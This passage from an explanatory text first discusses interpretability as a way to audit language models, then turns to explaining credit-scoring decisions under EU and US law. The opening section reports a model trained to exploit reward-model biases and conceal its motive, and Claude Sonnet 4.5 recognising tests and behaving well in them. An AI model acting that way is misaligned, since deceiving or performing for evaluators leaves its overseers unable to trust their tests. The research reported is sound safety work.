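Amodei hopes for something like a medical scan that would detect a finished model's tendencies to lie or seek power and any weaknesses in its safeguards. In 2025 he strongly expected interpretability to make this possible within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

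The best evidence for this hope comes from models in which researchers planted faults. Lindsey and colleagues studied one that had learned to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Further training had taught the model not to reveal its motive when asked. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 short dialogues tested, but in only one when the researchers removed the dialogue format. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

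A scan would need to do this, and asking the model would not have worked. But the researchers already knew the goal. Amodei describes a harder exercise in which several teams had to find a planted fault without being told what it was. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. A fault that nobody planted may be harder to recognise, since no one can confirm the diagnosis afterwards.

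Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also aimed to reverse engineer whole networks, but gave up that goal in December 2025. Its members now want each project to aim at a practical task with a measurable result. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse dictionaries, which they judged by how accurately the dictionaries reproduced a network's activity with few features. They later could not say what an improvement in that score meant. They learned more from testing the dictionaries on specific tasks. For example, they found that a classifier built from a few readable features generally did no better on unfamiliar data, contrary to what they had expected.

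They modelled the new approach on work at Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers found a pattern of activity associated with this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to understand the rest of the model to do this. The subtraction only partly removed the recognition, so the 8% figure does not measure how the model would behave if it did not recognise tests at all.

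Some researchers objected that important discoveries usually come from curiosity about how something works, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. On this view, people who work only on tasks with a foreseeable use will never build the science needed to solve the larger problems. Others replied that most progress is incremental, and that small reductions in risk add up. DeepMind's team does not claim that full reverse engineering is impossible or that everyone should stop pursuing it.

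Some researchers still pursue the ambitious aim of explaining a whole model. Ameisen and colleagues describe the goal of circuit research as a map with understandable parts and connections that hold for every input, and acknowledge that each of their own graphs holds for only one prompt. Gao and colleagues would like to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, a model from 2020, in the hope that the same circuit patterns recur in larger ordinary models. They concede that capable models may do complex things in ways that no simple description fits, as Lillicrap and Kording suspected in 2019. They also suggest a smaller project, in which researchers would train a sparse counterpart of a large model on one narrow subject, such as deception or refusals, and leave the rest of the model unexplained.

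## Credit scoring and the explanation a person is owed

Researchers who study a language model can choose which part of it to explain, but a company that turns down a customer because of a credit score may be legally required to explain that particular decision to the customer.

The leading European case on what such an explanation must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman identified as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When CK tried to find out why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score indicating that her credit standing was very good.

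The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain itself, and the company replied that its method was a trade secret. A court ruled against it in 2019. It supplied nothing further, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that it had already said enough. CK then went to another court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out exactly what the company should disclose. The expert's minimum was:

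1. the personal data used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
2. the mathematical formula for the score;
3. the value she received for each factor;
4. the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's explanation.

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a person subject to a fully automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*, the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. The right could therefore apply to Dun & Bradstreet's score, even though the phone operator made the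 final decision, and the Vienna court asked what Dun & Bradstreet's information had to include.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The right is meant to let her contest the decision, which she can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough, but an explanation is still required when the calculation is complex. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

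The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. Dun & Bradstreet's account of equal weighting was short and easy to understand, but it was inconsistent with the refusal. If the real assessment differed from the one CK received, the company has to explain the difference.

The company can't use trade secrecy as a blanket reason to refuse either. It has to give the supposedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much CK may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the expert's list of scores. A judge can therefore check an explanation that CK can't check herself. The subpostmasters didn't get such a check under the presumption that Horizon was working.

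### Points lost on a scorecard

For decades, many lenders have used scorecards, which give points for each item in an application and add them up. The points usually come from records of past loans, so a scorecard may be a learned program too, but anyone can follow the addition. Suppose a lender requires 200 points and an applicant gets 145. The figures are invented:

| Item | Applicant's points | Average of applicants who narrowly passed | Points lost |
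|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Missed payments | 55 | 80 | 25 |
| Age of oldest account | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Income | 45 | 38 | −7 |
| Total | 145 | 203 | 58 |

The lender can turn the largest losses in the applicant's score into reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "card balances too high". Here the first reason is card balances and the second is missed payments.

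But the order of the reasons depends on whom the applicant is compared with. The official commentary on the American credit rules also lets a lender compare the applicant with the average of all applicants. If that average is 48 points for card balances and 88 for missed payments, the applicant falls short by 28 and 33, and missed payments become the main reason. The applicant's score is the same, and both lists are accurate. Giving both reasons avoids this problem, but the applicant still doesn't learn that fixing only one would not be enough. Matching the applicants who narrowly passed on both items would bring the total to exactly 200.

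### Sharing the blame between two features

In a scorecard, card balances cost the same number of points whatever else is in the application. A learned model can make their effect depend on other features. High balances may matter little to someone with a steady salary and a great deal to someone whose income varies:

| Card balances | Income | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Steady | 4% |
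| High | Steady | 6% |
| Low | Irregular | 7% |
| High | Irregular | 19% |

Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 10%, and the applicant has high balances and an irregular income. Together these two features add 15 percentage points to the risk in the first row. If we start from that row and change the balances first, the balances add 2 points and income adds 13. If we change income first, income adds 3 points and the balances add 12.

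The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation among players, takes the average over all possible orders. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee made it a popular way to explain learned models, under the name SHAP. For this applicant:

share of card balances = ½(6 − 4) + ½(19 − 7) = 7

share of irregular income = ½(7 − 4) + ½(19 − 6) = 8

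The shares add up to 15, so they account for the whole difference. With *n* features, the share of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S have the applicant's values. Twenty features form more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the shares.

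These numbers could mislead an applicant who took them as advice. Paying off the card balances would lower the risk from 19% to 7%, and the lender would say yes. But the balances have a share of 7 points, so the applicant might expect the risk to fall only to 12%, which is still too high. The Shapley value divides the effect of the combination between the two features, whereas paying off the cards removes that effect entirely.

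The calculation also requires choosing what replaces a missing feature. Suppose a model uses only income, and everyone in the applicant's postcode has the same low income while everyone elsewhere earns more. The average predicted risk is 8% and hers is 14%. One version of the method invents people who combine her postcode with other incomes. It gives income all 6 points of the difference and the postcode none, which correctly describes what the model uses. Another version considers only combinations that occur in the data. In that data her postcode reveals her income, so each gets 3 points, although the model never uses the postcode. Software may report either result as a Shapley value.

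### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the applicant's data that would have led to a different decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving people such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly because a lender can do so without explaining how the model works inside. A computer looks for an altered record x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

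λ(f(x′) − target)² + distance(x, x′)

Here x is the real record, f is the model's output and λ sets how closely the output must match the target. The distance term keeps the altered record close to the real one.

The applicant in the table could be told that the lender would have accepted her with low card balances, or that it would have accepted her with a steady income. Which of these is closer to her actual application depends on how somebody chose to measure distance, because there is no natural way to compare a thousand euros of debt with a change of job. She would probably find the first explanation more useful.

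In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan point out that a change in a record may not correspond to anything a person can do. An action may also change several features at once. Someone who moves to a better-paid job will have a higher income but less time with their current employer. And the lender may have replaced its model by the time the applicant has followed the advice.

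Besides offering advice, an explanation can help a customer contest a decision, which was the purpose the European judges emphasised. "You would have been accepted if you lived in another district" is little help to someone who can't move, but it gives her a strong reason to complain. If a lender lists only changes that the customer can make, it may leave out facts like this. Even a complete list of counterfactuals wouldn't show that the model was right to use those facts.

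### Explanations that disagree or mislead

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues, compared popular explanation methods on the same models and found that they often ranked different features as most important. The data scientists interviewed for the paper had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Some of the disagreement is harmless, since methods that measure different things should give different results. But a refused applicant usually gets one explanation and isn't told what it measures.

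A dishonest lender could exploit these methods. SHAP and a similar tool called LIME alter an applicant's data many times and record how the model responds. Many of the altered records don't look like real people's data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built models that could distinguish these artificial records from real ones. In one test with German loan data, the model decided by gender when a record looked real and by a harmless feature when it looked artificial. Because the tools recorded mostly the harmless behaviour, their explanations could hide the discrimination.

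An inspector with access to the model could probably catch this trick by changing only the gender on real applications. CK couldn't have run that test from outside. She had already discovered that an explanation can mislead without a trick this clever. A lender could avoid most of these problems by using a readable model like the one for pneumonia risk, because the explanation would then come from the calculation itself.

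### Reasons for refusal in American law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to give rejected applicants an adverse-action notice. The notice must either state the specific main reasons for the rejection or tell applicants that they can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it doesn't require the lender to say how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short.

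This suits a scorecard well. For more complicated models, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. A law firm's summary, WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, lists multiple withdrawn items on credit refusals based on AI or complex models.

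The Act and Regulation B remain in force, so lenders still have to give specific reasons. But with the guidance withdrawn, the Bureau no longer explicitly states that complexity is no excuse. In Europe, a binding judgment now includes the same principle.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. As quoted in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, it entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the decision rests on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk, and when it significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness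 are high-risk.

An article published by AlgoSoc argues that the new right may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides an equivalent. But the GDPR right applies only to automated decisions, whereas Article 86 also covers final decisions that an employee makes on the basis of a system's output. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, says that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

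The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry, gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for the right to an explanation. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the high-risk rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act still became generally applicable on 2 August, but the rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will not apply to systems such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* shows, so on the wording of the Act it has applied since August 2026.

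An applicant refused credit today might still be unable to use Article 86. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk yet. The amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also says that the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Taken literally, this would exempt a bank's existing scoring system from Article 86 as well. A court may have to decide whether the legislators meant that. Until then, the GDPR right that CK used is safer to rely on.

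### Do machines face a stricter standard than people?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues argue that some demands for explainable AI are unreasonable because they rest on too flattering a view of human decision-makers. People often don't know what influenced their own choices. When we ask an official to justify a decision, we expect reasons stated in terms of beliefs and aims, not a description of the official's brain. They think an algorithm should have to provide the same kind of reasons, and that requiring an explanation of its inner workings could set a higher standard than is useful.

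The doctors who supplied MYCIN's rules support the first part of this argument, since they gave reasons that they plainly did not use. But in *AI, Explainability and Public Reason* (2021), Jocelyn Maclure objects that comparing one human mind with one network ignores the institutions around the human. A judge's private thoughts may be obscure, but the judge has to give public reasons, which lawyers can attack and a higher court can reject. On this view, an organisation that automates a decision should have to justify it in a comparable way, regardless of how well we understand brains.

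Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh go further in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) and defend a double standard in certain situations, with automated transport as a main example. There are good reasons for one in lending too. A prejudiced loan officer affects the applicants that officer handles, while a faulty model can refuse the same kind of applicant at every branch. We also have a lifetime's experience of how people make mistakes, but it is a poor guide to the mistakes of a learned program.

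A program is also easier to test than a loan officer. An officer cannot forget an applicant and consider her again as a man, but a computer can repeat the calculation with only that change in a fraction of a second. It is therefore reasonable to ask more of programs here. Being able to test them might even be a reason to prefer them, if the lender allows the tests.

The law is less one-sided than the debate suggests, since Regulation B requires reasons whether a person or a scoring system refused the loan. The European judgment concerns only automated decisions, but its standard is close to the one that Zerilli and colleagues recommend. It requires reasons that a customer can understand, rather than a bare formula or a full technical description. It is stricter than their standard because the reasons must also describe what the program really did. A court can order Dun & Bradstreet to hand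 over the calculation, whereas a loan officer who sincerely gave CK the wrong reason might never be found out.
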